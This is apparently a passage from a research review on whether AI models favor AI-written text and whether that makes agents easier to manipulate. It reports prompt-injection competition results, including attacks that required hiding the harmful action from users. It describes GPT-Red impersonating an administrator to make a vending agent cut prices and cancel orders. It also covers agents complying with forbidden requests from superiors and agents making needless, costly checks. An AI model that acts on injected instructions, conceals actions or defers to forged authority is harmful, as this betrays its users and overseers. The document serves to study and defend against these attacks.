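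One agent then sent the other a request from a public collection of requests that models should refuse. The requester sometimes outranked the other agent and sometimes ranked below it. GPT-5 judged whether the other agent had complied, and human checkers agreed with about four in five of its judgments. The table shows how often each model complied.

| Model | Requester had lower rank | Requester had higher rank |
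|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.1% | 11.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% |

All six models complied more often with a superior. Compliance rose by only 2.0 to 3.7 percentage points, but the starting rates were low, so the relative increase was about 30 to 60 percent. Rank had a similar effect on persuasion over ordinary topics. In Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, Vijjini attributes the pattern to imitation, since models learn from human conversations in which people defer to their superiors.

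This makes deference to rank a plausible alternative to the explanation that models favor their own kind. Every character was a human professional, so favoring other AIs can't explain the difference between the two columns. A defender that learned deference from human text might obey a supervising agent for the same reason it would obey a human manager.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the requester's rank, because the researchers changed the responder's character as well when they reversed the ranks. An agent playing a teacher might be more compliant than one playing a principal, regardless of who asks. Testing requests between two teachers and between two principals would have checked this. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because another table in the same paper gives smaller gaps for two of the models: 1.1 points instead of 2.1 for Llama 3.1 70B, and 1.8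 instead of 3.4 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Many of the requests, such as one for a dirty joke, were also far milder than releasing a payroll file.

Longer conversations did not help the requester. GPT-5's compliance with a higher-ranked requester fell slightly, from 7.6 percent at turn five to 7.1 percent at turn fifteen. By contrast, attackers in the research-steering test described earlier did better with more time, perhaps because they were pursuing a plan. When Vijjini and colleagues told GPT-5 to show no deference, its compliance fell to 0.3 percent or less with both kinds of requester. The same instruction had much less effect on Llama 3.1 8B, which still complied with 6.8 percent of requests from superiors.

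*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that, across 16 models, agents acted on unauthorized requests at similar rates whoever the sender was. The study inserted messages from various named senders into agents' tasks, asking for actions that the user had not allowed. When the sender was a friend, agents acted on about 48 percent of the requests. A name in a message may matter less than the role the agent has been given. Vijjini and colleagues told the agent that it was a subordinate, and in Lupinacci and colleagues' test, the agent's whole job was to carry out another agent's instructions.

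None of these studies includes an AI subordinate that asks its human-like superior for the payroll file. In that case, a kinship effect would make the superior more likely to release the file, because the requester is an AI, but a rank effect would make it less likely, because the requester is junior.

### How often injected instructions succeed

Most models in the test by Lupinacci and colleagues failed at least once, but newer models resist most individual attacks. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan in late 2025, 464 people made about 272,000 prompt injection attempts, of which 8,648, or about 3 percent, succeeded (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). Among the 13 models, the success rate ranged from 0.5 percent against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. For an attempt to succeed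 in most scenarios, the agent had to take the harmful action and conceal it in its reply to the user.

A model can be vulnerable in many scenarios even when few attempts succeed. Attacks succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, advantages they would often lack in practice. But each attack was a single planted message, so the competition doesn't measure what an adversary could achieve by arguing back. Most of the models also ran without reasoning first.

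General ability did not predict resistance well. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and the attackers' success rate was −0.31, which was not statistically significant with so few models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time on Gemini and 4.8 percent on Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues think that a model's family and training matter more. To predict which models resist attacks, a measure of AI-AI bias would therefore have to capture something about that training that general ability does not.

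Claude Opus 4.6's resistance to attack depended heavily on the setting, according to figures from Anthropic's February 2026 documentation reported by VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning turned on and no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6 percent of cases without the safeguards and 57.1 percent with them.

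Repeated attempts are also not independent. If each attempt had a separate 17.8 percent chance of succeeding, 200 of them would almost never all fail, yet they all failed in about a fifth of the cases without safeguards. Some situations must be much harder to exploit than others, so a defender's average rate is a poor guide to how it will handle a particular file and policy.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 against automated attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the Sol version failed about 0.05 percent of the time when a user tried to override higher-priority instructions. Attacks hidden in material from a tool succeeded more often, on average 3.77 percent of the time against Sol, 3.32 percent against Terra and 2.94 percent against Luna. The two kinds of attack used different tasks, so the gap doesn't reflect only where the attack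 came from. The rates apply to OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance of a breach in everyday use.

More recent models appear to have improved further. Anthropic says Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's injection benchmark in June 2026. In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant than GPT-5.6 Sol to jailbreaks, a related but different kind of attack in which users try to get around a model's safety rules. Gray Swan's competition has continued with new scenarios, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds through August 2026 and a larger public challenge against agents in commercial use. New rounds matter because companies can train their models on old attacks.

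None of these figures says whether AI attackers have an advantage over human ones.

### Attacks written by people and by models

The closest comparison comes from GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to find weaknesses in other models. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) took scenarios from the 2025 Gray Swan competition, replaced the human attacks with attacks by models, and used GPT-5.1 as the defender in every case.

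| Attacker | Could it test attacks on the defender first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, without special training | No | About level with people |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | Yes | Clearly better than people |
| GPT-Red | Yes | Best of all |

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for people. Most of that lead seems to come from practice and training, so it may not be strong support for the message-level prediction. In the first row of the table, GPT-5.5's attacks were also model-written, yet they did about as well as human ones when GPT-5.5 couldn't practice on the defender. If defenders were much more compliant with AI prose, those attacks should have had an advantage. The attacker and the defender even came from the same company, which should have helped if models favor text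 like their own.

The comparison can't rule out a smaller style effect, because the attackers chose what to say as well as how to say it. GPT-5.5's attacks might have had weaker ideas than the human attacks and made up for them with more appealing prose. The human competitors could also see models' replies and revise their attacks before submitting them, so GPT-5.5 matched them with less information. If some competitors drafted their attacks with a chatbot, the human attacks were partly AI-written. Having a model rewrite the human attacks without changing their content would test the message-level prediction much more directly.

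Tests on GPT-5.6 raise a similar problem. No human attacks from the 2025 competition succeeded against it, and the one recorded success was a grading error. GPT-Red's attacks in the same scenarios succeeded just under 4 percent of the time. But people had written their attacks for older models, while GPT-Red could practice on GPT-5.6. A fair comparison would give people the same access. Wallace and colleagues also caution that GPT-Red is not better than people at everything, since people may think of new kinds of attack.

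Some attacks work across many defenders, much as GPT-4's product descriptions appealed to every model that read them. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, 44 attacks selected from those that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44 to 81 percent against the other models. Attacks that had worked on the much weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus. Messages can therefore have features that make many models comply, but human competitors created these attacks, and nothing indicates that their shared features were those of AI prose.

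Many attacks that an early version of GPT-Red found against one defender failed when the researchers reused them against others. An attacker that can study its target may gain more from finding that model's particular weaknesses than from writing in a style that models generally prefer.

GPT-Red also succeeded against an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, it posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents as well, and cancel another customer's order. A person posing as the same administrator might have done just as well.

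## What safety training and explicit warnings change

A defender usually has two reasons to be wary of what it reads, and the shopping assistant in the kettle test had neither. Its training teaches it whose instructions to follow, and its operator or its own experience may warn it that the other side is unreliable. Either could weaken AI-AI bias itself, or leave it just as strong but stop it from affecting what the defender does.

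### How models learn whose instructions count

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by source. Fixed rules that nobody can override come first, followed by system messages from OpenAI, instructions from the developer, requests from the user, and default guidelines that context is enough to override. The model's own earlier messages, tool outputs and quoted text have no authority, and an instruction inside a tool output counts only if a higher-level instruction delegates authority to it. The model should collect every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflict with a higher level, have been replaced by a later message at the same level, or look like mistakes.

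Developers can teach this ranking through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a good score. OpenAI's IH-Challenge, a training dataset from March 2026, contains tasks in which instructions from different levels conflict and the model should follow the higher one. The tasks are deliberately simple and their results can be checked objectively, so a model that fails probably didn't follow the ranking, rather than lacking the skill to do the task. OpenAI tests adherence to the spec with 596 short conversations that cover 225 of the spec's clauses, each with a description of what counts as compliance. In one conversation, the developer has told the model to answer only in haiku, no matter what.

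*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that Anthropic also uses its constitution in training, to produce artificial examples and to rank the model's responses.

The constitution comes close to ruling out a source-level effect. Anthropic wants Claude to treat a party as an operator (a business that deploys Claude) or a user according to its role in the conversation, not the kind of entity it is. Claude should apply the same values and judgment to other AIs as to humans in the same roles, while staying sensitive to relevant differences. It should be courteous to courteous agents but need not follow their instructions. A Claude defender that released the file to "audit agent" after refusing "Dana in audit" would therefore depart from the constitution, unless the company had given the agent more authority than Dana.

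Two other rules apply to the payroll file. If a user's message contains unverified text supposedly from the operator, Claude should trust that text no more than it trusts the user. Claude should also be warier of text that would unlock something than of text that would make it more cautious, so it should be especially suspicious of a forged sign-off that would unlock the file.

Other agents can still gain authority by accident. The Model Spec lists five message roles (system, developer, user, assistant and tool). None is specifically for other agents, and the user role is also a catch-all for data. If a developer passes another agent's messages to the defender in the user role, those messages get a user's authority. The peer in Lupinacci and colleagues' test had this kind of advantage. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic's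 document hardly discusses communication between models. That seems a little unfair, since the document has rules for agents that aren't Claude's principals, but Anthropic expects to write more detailed guidance for multi-agent systems.

### A taste can survive a refusal

Teaching a model whom to obey need not change which prose it likes. Let x stand for how strongly everything except the prose favors saying yes, and let b stand for the extra push from AI-written prose. If the two simply add up on a logistic scale, then

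probability of yes = 1 / (1 + e^−(x + b))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b is 1. In the kettle test, the two descriptions differ only in their prose, so x is 0, and AI prose raises a description's chance of being chosen from 50 to 73 percent. If training and a clear policy put x at −6 for the payroll file, AI prose raises the chance of release from 0.25 to 0.67 percent.

The defender's preference for AI prose is the same in both cases, but its effect on the chance of release shrinks from 23 percentage points to less than half a point. AI prose still makes release almost three times as likely, which matters if an attacker can try thousands of times. Training could help by lowering b or by pushing x down further, but a kettle test would detect only the change in b.

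Controls outside the model can work even when training fails. TechRepublic recommends that application software check every tool call against what the user is authorized to do, and that a person approve data exports. With these controls, a defender that believed the story about the auditors still couldn't send the file unless the person approving the export believed it too.

### Before and after post-training

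The chat models in the kettle test had been through post-training, so ordinary post-training evidently doesn't remove the preference for AI text and might even help create it. The closest evidence comes from studies of whether models recognize their own writing.

*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) found that the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognize its own text. The base version, which had not been through post-training, could barely distinguish either version's text from human writing, if at all. When the texts differed in length, the base model wrongly picked the shorter ones as its own, while the chat model correctly picked the longer ones, apparently because post-training had taught it at least one feature of its own style.

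G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for recognition without asking the models about it. They measured how uncertain a model was about the next token as it read, using the entropy

H = −Σ p_v log p_v

where p_v is the probability the model gives to each possible next token v. Entropy is zero when the model is certain and rises as it spreads its bets. Five chat models each read answers that all five had written to the same 20 prompts, and every model was most certain when reading its own. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B showed almost no such difference. The effect was also essentially absent in chat models with about 2 billion parameters and was largest at about 70 billion.

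The study then followed one model, OLMo 3 32B, through the stages of its post-training. The table shows whether the model was more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text.

| Stage | Text in the assistant's role | Text in the user's role, or with no role |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | No difference | No difference |
| After learning from example answers | More certain | Less certain |
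| After learning from preferred and rejected answers | More certain | More certain |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Slightly larger gap | Gap grew most here |

The right-hand column matters more for a defender, because a hostile agent's messages come from outside, not from the defender's own earlier words. Recognition appeared in that column only in the later stages. If AI-AI bias developed the same way, a fully trained model would have more of it than a partly trained one.

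That condition may well not hold, because low entropy means that a model is confident about the next word, not that it likes or believes what it reads. The comparison was also between a model's own text and other models' text, whereas Żatuchin's results suggest that models mostly share a preference for AI-written products and abstracts. None of these studies measured AI-AI bias before and after post-training. G. and Lindsey add that they tested simple prompts, not agents whose own text alternates with tool outputs and documents.

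A model's own account of what it recognizes may not be conclusive either. G. and Lindsey had a model report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer, and found that these reports relied on a different internal process from the one that influenced its entropy. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier findings on recognition as mixed, including one study in which models asked to pick out their own answer picked the one they judged best.

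### Less flattery, but not more refusal

It is unknown whether further training that reduced AI-AI bias would also improve refusal, but a similar question has been studied for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (Wang, Zou and Wu, 2026) tested the plausible idea that a less sycophantic model would also be readier to refuse, using three Qwen3.5 models with 2, 9 and 35 billion parameters.

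For each model, they collected 1,400 pairs of answers to the same requests, one answer sycophantic and the other independent, and found the internal feature that differed most between them. They then trained the model on 1,000 sycophantic answers and 1,000 ordinary ones while artificially adding that feature to its internal activity. After training, they removed the addition. The method works a bit like training wheels, which keep a child upright but leave the child with less balance to learn. Because the researchers supplied some of the sycophancy from outside, the model had less of it to learn. In their simplified account, adding an amount β changes the sycophancy that the model retains by

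−(w / (w + ρ)) β

where w is the pull of the training examples and ρ is the model's resistance to change. Adding the feature during training should therefore leave less sycophancy behind, and subtracting it should leave more.

Adding the feature at moderate doses reduced sycophancy. In the largest model, the share of sycophantic answers was 53.5 percentage points lower than after ordinary training on the same examples, but the refusal rate on 296 plainly harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points, but refusal also fell by 7.1 points. Refusal fell slightly in the middle-sized model too. Subtracting the feature made all three models much more sycophantic and had little effect on refusal. Adding randomly chosen features sometimes improved refusal as much as adding this one.

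The results were better when the researchers added a few sentences expressing praise, trust, dependence or disappointment to the same harmful requests. The table shows how much the refusal rate changed under this pressure, in percentage points.

| Model | Lost after ordinary training on sycophantic answers | Regained by adding the feature |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 7.8 | 17.6 |
| 9 billion | 25.3 | 14.5 |
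| 35 billion | 27.7 | 26.4 |

These models received larger doses of the feature than the models in the plain test did, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. But for the largest model at the larger dose, the gain under pressure was 4.9 times the gain on plain requests.

Most of the benefit came from repairing damage the researchers had done by training the models to flatter. Only the smallest model refused more often under pressure than it had before any of this training. Wang and colleagues describe some of the training settings as exploratory. The added sentences told the models to answer directly, and most told them not to refuse or lecture, so the test did not separate the effect of social pressure from that of a plain instruction to comply.

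If AI-AI bias works like sycophancy, removing it might help a defender resist requests that depend on polished prose but not bare requests. This is only an analogy, because sycophancy concerns what the user wants to hear, while AI-AI bias concerns who wrote the text or seems to have written it.

### Resisting bad arguments without rejecting good ones

Training can make models less suggestible. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Wei and others used artificial examples to make models less sensitive to users' irrelevant opinions. A defender's task is harder because some of what it is told is relevant, such as when the auditors are real and the manager has approved the release. If the training examples contain only bad arguments, a model can get a perfect score by never changing its answer, so developers also need examples of corrections it should accept.

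Too much resistance would be a problem, because a model that no argument could persuade could not learn from a peer the way Laustsen and colleagues' models did on sarcasm. A test of a more resistant defender should therefore also count how often the defender grants legitimate requests. The refusal tests in the sycophancy study used only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the models became worse at granting legitimate ones.

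### Prompts that encourage or discourage trust

Instructions can also change how much an agent trusts its partner. *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models* (Buyl, Fettach and colleagues, 2025) paired copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3 and had one copy try to change the other's answer to contentious questions. In some conditions, the copies first made small talk for three turns or had a prewritten friendly conversation in their history. In others, the listener's instructions described an existing relationship between them. For each question, the persuader sent the same argument in every condition.

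All of these ways of building trust made the listeners easier to persuade. Telling a listener that its partner was an AI had much less effect, and the researchers conclude that this knowledge alone doesn't increase trust. That counts somewhat against the source-level prediction, although they didn't test a human partner for comparison. The conditions that most increased the trust listeners reported on a questionnaire were not reliably the ones that made them easier to persuade, and on some measures the relation was strongly negative. An operator therefore can't reliably judge the danger by asking a defender whether it trusts the agent it is talking to.

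If instructions to be trusting make a model easier to persuade, instructions to be distrustful might make it harder, but Buyl and colleagues didn't test any. Cautions have helped in other experiments. In Vaid's experiment, the caution was a warning from the honest agent. In Xu and colleagues' hiring experiment, it was an instruction to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the resumes, which helped especially with Llama.

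The hiring experiment comes closest to measuring AI-AI bias under an explicit caution, but nobody in it was hostile and no choice broke a rule. None of these studies warned a defender about a hostile sender and then compared its responses to AI-written and human-written requests.

More precise information about a partner doesn't always help. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) gave models the exact probabilities that their partners were in a reliable or unreliable state. Across 24 scenarios, GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six earlier mistakes but made three new ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The models evidently had trouble turning a correct belief about a partner into a good decision, so a defender may fully believe a warning and still not act any better.

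### Trust learned from experience

An agent can also learn from its partner's record. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, studied this with a game in which four agents each solve one puzzle and escape if one of them submits all four correct answers. An agent can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. An agent that submits a wrong answer dies, but if nobody submits, the game eliminates an agent at random. Three agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script. Chen measured trust by how much less the agents checked than a version of the same model with no memory of earlier games.

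When the scripted teammate was always right, the four more capable models cut their checking by roughly 60 to 85 percent. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks per game to 0.4. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, only dropped from 6.2 to 5.7. An attacker could reduce checking in the same way by being right for long enough to build trust.

Some models checked more when their teammate had made mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game with a perfect teammate and 2.5 when the teammate gave two wrong answers after three good games, still well below the 4.9 it made without memory. After a single mistake in the first game, Gemini 3.1 Pro checked about as much as it did without memory, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked as rarely as it did with a perfect teammate.

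The timing of mistakes also mattered. After two mistakes in a row, Sonnet aimed 57 percent of its checks at the unreliable teammate, compared with 24 percent when the two mistakes were four games apart. A deceptive agent might therefore attract less suspicion by spacing out its lies. But Chen's scripted teammate was merely unreliable and never argued or tried to hide anything. The game also had no human teammates, so it doesn't show whether models forgive an AI more readily than a person.

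### What constant checking costs

Chen's survival rates and causes of death let us compare the benefits and drawbacks of suspicion. The table covers the games in which the scripted teammate made mistakes on some schedule.

| Model | Checks per game | Deaths from wrong answers, per 100 agents | Deaths because nobody submitted, per 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.9 | 5.0 | 10.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 12.3 |
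| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2.9 | 5.6 | 19.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.3 | 4.4 | 21.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.6 | 0.6 | 55.6 |

Flash almost never lost an agent to a wrong answer, but it lost far more agents to indecision than its caution saved. Among the other five models, those that checked more didn't reliably have fewer deaths from wrong answers. Flash also submitted answers only about half as often as GPT-5.1, so it had fewer chances to be wrong. The models differed in ability as well as in suspicion, and each failure schedule had only ten runs per model.

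Chen concludes that requiring agents to check one another as much as possible is not a safety policy. That is right for work in which delay is harmful, but delay was unusually harmful in the game because someone died whenever nobody acted. A defender that refuses to release a file usually just makes an honest colleague wait.

Chu and Huang could say exactly when a check was worth its price, because they had specified every cost and probability in their 324 scenarios. The expected cost of taking action a after a history h is

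Q(h, a) = E[cost now | h, a] + Σ_o P(o | h, a) V(h, a, o)

where o is what the agent might learn from the action, and V is the lowest expected cost of everything that follows. A check is worthwhile only if it lowers later costs by more than its fee. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a check that saved 0.046.

In 32 scenarios where the best choice was not to check, Claude Sonnet 5 checked anyway in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models made 108 needless checks, 61 of which could not have reduced later costs. GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97 percent of the full set of scenarios, so a capable model can largely avoid needless checks. The partners in these scenarios could fail, but they weren't trying to deceive anyone.

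The same reasoning favors checking when a mistake would be expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that phoning the manager costs $5 of staff time and always exposes a false request, and that a leak of the payroll file costs $100,000. The call is worth making whenever the chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 20,000. A company could reserve such calls for actions that are hard to undo and let routine requests through. The call would work equally well against AI and human attackers, because the manager's answer doesn't depend on who wrote the request or how well they wrote it.

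## How strongly the bias could predict vulnerability

In the earlier example, AI prose raised the chance of a payroll release from 0.25 to 0.67 percent. That calculation assumed that the prose influences a defender as much as it does a shopping assistant, which nobody has measured.

### How much of the preference carries over

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. A model that picks the AI-written text 80 percent of the time has preference odds of 0.8/0.2, or 4. The natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39, is the push b in the earlier formula. Let k be the share of that push that carries over from choosing to complying. If a defender complies with a request in human prose with probability p_H, and with the same request in AI prose with probability p_A, then

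ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) = ln(p_H / (1 − p_H)) + k ln 4

Removing the logarithms gives

odds of complying with AI prose = odds of complying with human prose × 4^k

Suppose the defender complies with 2 percent of forbidden requests written in human prose, a baseline invented for illustration. Its odds of complying are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. With full carry-over, the odds quadruple to 0.0816, a probability of 0.0816/1.0816, or about 7.5 percent. One-tenth carry-over multiplies the odds by only 4^0.1, or about 1.15.

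| Carry-over k | Odds multiplied by | Compliance with AI prose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 2.3% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.9% |
| 1 | 4 | 7.5% |

A choice rate of 80 percent is compatible with every row. Solving for k shows why:

k = [ln(p_A / (1 − p_A)) − ln(p_H / (1 − p_H))] / ln(preference odds)

Choice experiments measure only the denominator of k. Measuring the numerator requires asking one defender for the same forbidden thing in both AI-written and human-written prose. k doesn't have to lie between 0 and 1. It could be negative in a defender whose developers trained it on AI-written attacks, and it could be larger when the policy is unclear than when it is explicit. GPT-5.5's unpracticed attacks did about as well as human ones, but this is only weak evidence that k is small, because the two sets of attacks also differed in content.

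### When nearly every choice goes one way

The denominator is also hard to measure when the preference is strong. With full carry-over and the same 2 percent baseline, a model that picks AI text 95 percent of the time would comply with 28 percent of AI-written requests, while one that picks it 99 percent of the time would comply with 67 percent. The product experiment by Laurito and colleagues had at most 220 trials for each pair of models, so those two choice rates would differ by at most about nine trials.

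Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, got around this ceiling. They showed models two matched products, either headphones or coffee machines, and added one sentence to one of them, such as a claim that it was a best-seller. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent, until the model chose it only half the time. Six of the cues won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, yet the price premium that canceled them ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. Cues could even rank in the opposite order on the two measures. A low-stock warning won more choices than a statement that nine out of ten buyers keep the product (rather than that one in ten returns it), but the statement about buyers had one of the largest premiums.

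None of these cues compared AI prose with human prose. The same method would work for that comparison if researchers raised the price of the kettle with the AI-written description. This would better measure the preference within one model, but it would not rank models fairly. A model that gives little weight to price will accept a large premium even for a cue that has little influence on it. Buecheler and colleagues therefore report a profile for each model instead of a single score.

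### Why a ranking of models needs so many models

Even if the bias carried over fully within each model, models with a stronger bias would not necessarily be easier to persuade, because defenders also differ in how often they comply regardless of who wrote the message. In the Gray Swan competition, attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent against one model to 8.5 percent against another. Suppose these were the rates for human-written attacks, and that the first model picked AI text 90 percent of the time while the second had no preference. Full carry-over would raise the first model's rate to 4.3 percent, about half the second's.

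Suppose, though, that bias and vulnerability really are correlated across models. Measurement error makes the correlation look weaker, because noise adds to the spread of each set of scores without adding to what the two have in common. A measure's reliability is the correlation between two rounds of scores for the same models, and the observed correlation is

r_observed = r_true × √(reliability of the bias score × reliability of the vulnerability score)

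With an invented true correlation of 0.5 and invented reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √0.42, or about 0.32. The number of models that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation r, using the usual 5 percent threshold for significance, is roughly

n = 3 + (2.80 / z)², where z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r))

Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.5 would take about 29 models, and detecting one of 0.32 would take about 72. Yang and colleagues' study of judges, one of the larger studies described so far, had 20. A study of that size would have only about a 28 percent chance of detecting the weaker correlation. The observed correlation would have to be at least 0.44 to be significant, so a significant result would overstate a true correlation of 0.32.

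Reliability is probably the smaller problem for the bias score. Żatuchin found 29 combinations of writer and chooser that Laurito and colleagues had run more than once. The median spread between runs was 1.2 percentage points, though some combinations varied much more. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) also reports high reliability when models answer psychological questionnaires repeatedly, although it was lower for some traits.

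Vulnerability is harder to measure because good defenders rarely fail. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders' true failure rates average 2 percent and typically differ from that average by one percentage point. A test with 200 requests per model would have a reliability of only about 0.5, because chance would move each score by about a percentage point. With 1,000 requests, reliability would rise to about 0.84. These estimates include only random error, and changing the prompt can alter a model's behavior far more than rerunning the same prompt does.

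### Models from the same family

Finding 72 models would not solve the problem if many were closely related. Models from one company often share training data and post-training methods, so a second model from the same company partly repeats the evidence from the first. Linguists face the same difficulty, and *Evolution and trade-off dynamics of functional load* (2021), a study of sound patterns, warns that treating related languages as independent observations is statistically invalid.

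If the families are equally large and no real correlation exists, the effective number of models is about

n / (1 + (m − 1) c_b c_v)

where m is the number of models per family, and c_b and c_v are the shares of the variation in bias and vulnerability that lie between families. Suppose there are eight families of nine models and both shares are 0.6, again invented figures. The 72 models then provide about as much evidence as 19 independent ones.

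A correlation across model families may also be a poor guide to models within a family. In a worked example about grammar, *Computational Typology* (2025) estimates that a correlation across language families very probably lies between 0.49 and 0.86. For languages within a family, its estimate ranges from −0.67 to 0.98. If AI-AI bias followed the same pattern, it might help a company choose between developers but not between models from the same developer.

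Adding models is a more efficient way to detect an effect than adding trials. In Żatuchin's power calculations for the own-model premium, five models with 200 trials per cell would have a 66 percent chance of detecting a five-point premium. Increasing the trials to 3,000 per cell would raise that chance to 85 percent. Increasing the models to eight, still with 200 trials per cell, would raise it to 86 percent with far fewer trials in total.

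### Correlation without causation

The two scores could also correlate because something else affects both, such as general compliance. Some models may be more willing to do whatever a text urges, and AI-written product descriptions may urge a purchase more forcefully than those written by human sellers. A compliant model would then choose the AI-described kettle and release the file to a hostile AI, but it would release the file just as easily to a forceful human.

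A common cause doesn't have to be very strong to produce a misleading correlation. If general compliance had a correlation of 0.6 with each score, it would by itself produce a correlation of 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36, between them, which is more than the 0.32 in the example above. Researchers can adjust for compliance statistically, but an imperfect measure removes only part of its influence. If the compliance measure had a reliability of 0.7, a correlation of about 0.14 would remain after the adjustment, even if the bias had no effect on vulnerability.

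Differences in capability could push the correlation between bias and vulnerability up or down. For example, a weak model may choose by position, as Qwen1.5-4B often did, and so look unbiased, but also misread its policy and release the file. A stronger model may read both descriptions closely enough to form a preference and also follow its policy better. Together, these models would produce a negative correlation, which could hide a real tendency for AI prose to increase compliance with hostile requests.

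Familiarity with AI prose is similarly ambiguous. Training a model on large amounts of other models' output might make it prefer such prose and imitate their refusals only shallowly. But if that output included many attacks, the model might prefer the prose and still resist the requests. OpenAI has trained against automated attacks, so this possibility is not just theoretical.

A correlation from any of these causes could still be a warning sign, but it would give a developer no reason to expect that removing the bias would make a defender safer. Other measures taken alone have also been poor predictors, such as certainty and size in the study by Laustsen and colleagues and opinion change in the study by Jeong and colleagues.

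### Floors and ceilings in refusal

A test can miss a real relation when nearly every defender refuses or nearly every defender gives in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a very good defender complies with 0.05 percent of requests in human prose. If preference odds of 4 carried over fully to compliance, the rate for AI-written requests would be four times as high, or 0.2 percent. But a test with only 200 AI-written requests would record no failures about two-thirds of the time, and the bias would then appear to have no effect.

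At the other extreme, a defender's compliance rate would rise only from 98 to 99.5 percent. When every model gets the same score, as in the peer test by Lupinacci and colleagues, no measure of bias can correlate with the scores. The most informative requests are those that a defender sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with.

The result also depends on whether a study measures changes in compliance in percentage points or in odds. If prose raises one defender's compliance from 10 to 20 percent, it adds ten percentage points and multiplies the odds by 2.25. If it raises another's from 0.1 to 0.4 percent, it adds only 0.3 points but multiplies the odds by about 4. The first defender is more dangerous to its owner, but prose has a stronger relative effect on the second. A study that mixed the two scales could find either one more vulnerable.

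### What tests of human prejudice have predicted

Psychologists have spent more than two decades on a similar problem and still disagree about whether scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) predict discrimination. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures when the categories are paired in different ways. Someone who sorts faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words gets a score that indicates a preference for White people.

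*Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test* (2009), by Greenwald, Poehlman and colleagues, combined 122 reports on many topics and found an average correlation of 0.274 between IAT scores and behavior, judgments or bodily responses. Self-reports were better predictors overall, at 0.361, but not on race. Oswald, Mitchell and colleagues (2013), in *Predicting Ethnic and Racial Discrimination*, looked only at race and ethnicity and found an average correlation of 0.14. They called the IAT a poor predictor of every outcome except brain activity, and found that simple questions about people's attitudes predicted about as poorly.

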